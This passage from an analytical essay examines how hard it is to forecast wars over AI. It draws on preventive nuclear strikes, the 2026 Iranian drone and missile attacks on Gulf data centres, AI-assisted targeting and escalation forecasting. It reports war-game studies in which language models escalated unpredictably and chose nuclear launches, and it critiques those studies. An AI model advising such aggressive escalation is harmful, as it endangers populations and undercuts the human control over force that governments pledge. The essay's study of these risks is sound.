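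The agreed thresholds didn't make attacks on Iran easy to predict either. In 2012 Ehud Barak argued that Israel had only months before Iran's programme became immune to attack, and Israel attacked 13 years later. Claims that China must act before the United States reaches superintelligence rest on the same reasoning about a closing window, but that window is harder to observe.

The nuclear cases also point to a different attacker from the one in Delaney's example. In Iraq, Syria and Iran, stronger states attacked a country that had no nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear programmes from 1941 to 2000, found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had fought the other country before, when it was highly autocratic and when their foreign policy interests diverged. China fits the description of a highly autocratic target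 better than the United States does. Both patterns are consistent with Burdette and Demelash's view that the leader in AI is more likely to be the aggressor, but they come mostly from cases in which the target could not destroy the attacker's cities.

### Data centres in a war about something else

States have already bombed data centres, though not to win a race in AI. The day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran sent swarms of drones at American data centres in the Gulf (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). More than six months later, Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline. Some customers lost their data permanently (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's main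 data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise*, 2026).

Mueller had warned in 2025 that AI sites could become targets in wars with other causes. The warning was sound, but he gave no probability, so it was not a forecast. Iran had an obvious reason to hit expensive American property within its reach, and there is no sign that it cared which AI models ran there.

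The episode would still confuse anyone scoring predictions. A contract on whether a state would "attack AI infrastructure" by 2027 might have paid out, and people who had predicted a war over AI could have claimed they were right. Such a contract needs to name the motive, or at least the countries.

A war over Taiwan could produce the same confusion on a larger scale, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The forecasting guide *Forecast Factors* put the chance of a full-scale Chinese invasion by 2035 at 15%. If the United States had a 50% chance of joining that war, and the United States and China then had a 50% chance of striking data centres or chip plants on each other's soil, the overall chance of such strikes would be about 4%. That is as high as the estimate for an attack meant to halt AI, and counting damage to Taiwan's own chip plants would raise it, but the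 cause would be the old dispute over Taiwan.

### AI in military decisions

AI could start or speed up a war even if nobody wanted a rival's data centres. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help select targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). Leaders had already decided to attack, so this is evidence about the pace of a war, not about how it starts.

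Speed could still affect whether a war starts. A government that expects an enemy to destroy 1,000 targets on the first day has more reason to shoot first in a crisis, or to let software launch its defences without waiting for an order. Nobody has shown that this has happened in a real crisis.

Most of the direct evidence about how AI would behave comes from war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models control eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear launches.

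In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play opposing leaders of nuclear powers. Tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of the 21 games. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply, and no model chose to give way completely.

These percentages come from games whose designers chose the crises and made nuclear weapons an option, and the models had no population to lose, so they are not forecasts. A model may also choose moves to suit a dramatic war game. No state has used a nuclear weapon in any crisis since 1945, and only about one in five crises that opened without violence has led to serious fighting, so a simulator that uses nuclear weapons 95% of the time is badly calibrated as a model of real governments. The games are better evidence about the advice a model might give a general during a crisis.

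Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, came closer to a fair comparison by giving the same fictional US–China crisis to teams of national security experts and to language models. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. However, the experts were still playing a game, and they too may be bolder in a game than presidents are.

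Human experts don't provide a firm standard for forecasting nuclear crises. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, ran three workshops with 36 people, including skilled forecasters and nuclear specialists. The participants estimated the chance that hypothetical clashes between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, each beginning with 25 deaths, would escalate through five further stages to a nuclear attack on an American state. In one China scenario, the estimates differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the scenario were run once a second, one estimate implied an all-out nuclear war after about 11 seconds, and another implied that it would take more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

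Part of this spread comes from multiplying probabilities. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10% chance reaches 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each 1% reaches 1 in 10 billion. Forecasts of war driven by AI also multiply the chances of several steps, with even less history to check each step against. Specialists agreed with one another no more than the rest did, and their field made no difference to how likely they thought escalation was.

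Governments have responded mainly with promises to keep people in charge. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America (November 2026).

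These statements should barely lower a forecast, because governments would make them whether or not their armed forces were handing decisions to software. A rule that a person must approve each strike also leaves open how long that person has to decide and whether they can see the evidence. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that the Pentagon seemed to have no standing guidance on using AI in nuclear command. By contrast, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI won't start a nuclear war soon. This forecast will be as hard to score as the warnings it responds to, because it gives no date.

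### Would anyone see it coming?

AI may also change the warning signs that every forecaster in the earlier cases relied on. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026) treats hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions, and its recommendations to the US military include using AI for deception. Armed forces that did so would be harder for forecasters to read.

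In the earlier example, a surge of tanker aircraft and an embassy evacuation together raised the chance of a strike that week from 4% to 38%. If better deception hid half of the real surges, the same two signs would raise it only to 24%. Seeing no surge would also be less reassuring, because it would cut the odds of a strike by an eighth instead of by half.

Better surveillance should make attacks easier to predict, since software can compare far more satellite pictures than people can. But before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, commercial satellite pictures clearly showed its army, and French and German officials still expected no invasion. More pictures will help only if they show preparations that a government would not make as a bluff.

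AI helped to choose the targets in the 2026 war with Iran. The build-up was public knowledge ten days before the attack, but forecasters still mostly got the date wrong. The ships and fuel needed for attacks of this size will probably remain visible for years.

A cyberattack to sabotage an AI project would give forecasters less warning than an airstrike, because it doesn't require moving tankers. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of experts has been the main limit on the strategic effects of such operations, and that AI will ease it. The victim might not know who was responsible, or might mistake the damage for an accident. Forecasters will therefore have the least warning of the attacks that MAIM makes most likely, and the worst data for scoring their forecasts afterwards.

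### What past errors can't settle

The failed forecasts about Iran from 2006 to 2012 are a good reason to distrust anyone who confidently dates a war over AI, but a poor reason to dismiss the risk of one, since the forecasters were judging Israeli politics, not a technology that did not yet exist. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow declared it a certainty that nuclear bombs would go off within ten years, and they did not. He was wrong to call it certain, but we can't tell from his error whether the risk that decade was 1% or 40%.

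Experts failed to foresee Pearl Harbor, the 1973 war and the invasion of Ukraine, so their calm is weak evidence that peace will last. These failures don't make any particular war likely, including one over AI, because experts were also calm before thousands of weeks in which nothing happened. Arguments that a war would be too ruinous to start also deserve caution. In the 1890s the Polish banker Ivan Bloch predicted that modern rifles and artillery would turn a great European war into a ruinous stalemate, and concluded that such a war had become practically impossible. He was right about the fighting, but the war happened anyway. French intelligence made the same mistake about Ukraine in 2022, and people who think a war over AI would be too ruinous to start could be making it too.

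*Predicting a global catastrophe*, a forum post, generalised from one case, the invasion of Ukraine, to suggest that in a future catastrophe people should trust prediction markets and official alarms and ignore most pundits. Commenters objected that one example could not support this, and that officials had also been sure about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The warnings about Ukraine came from a government with sources inside Moscow and concerned a kind of war that analysts had seen before. No government has a record of warning about attacks on AI projects.

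Evidence about the particular rivalry should move the estimate, such as a public statement by Washington or Beijing that it would use force to stop a named AI capability. If such a statement would come before half of all attacks, and in one in ten decades without an attack, it would raise the estimate from 4% to about 17%. New air defences around data centres would be weaker evidence, because a cautious government would build them anyway after what happened in Bahrain. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry more resilient for that reason. Resilience would also give a rival less reason to attack, because an attack would achieve less.
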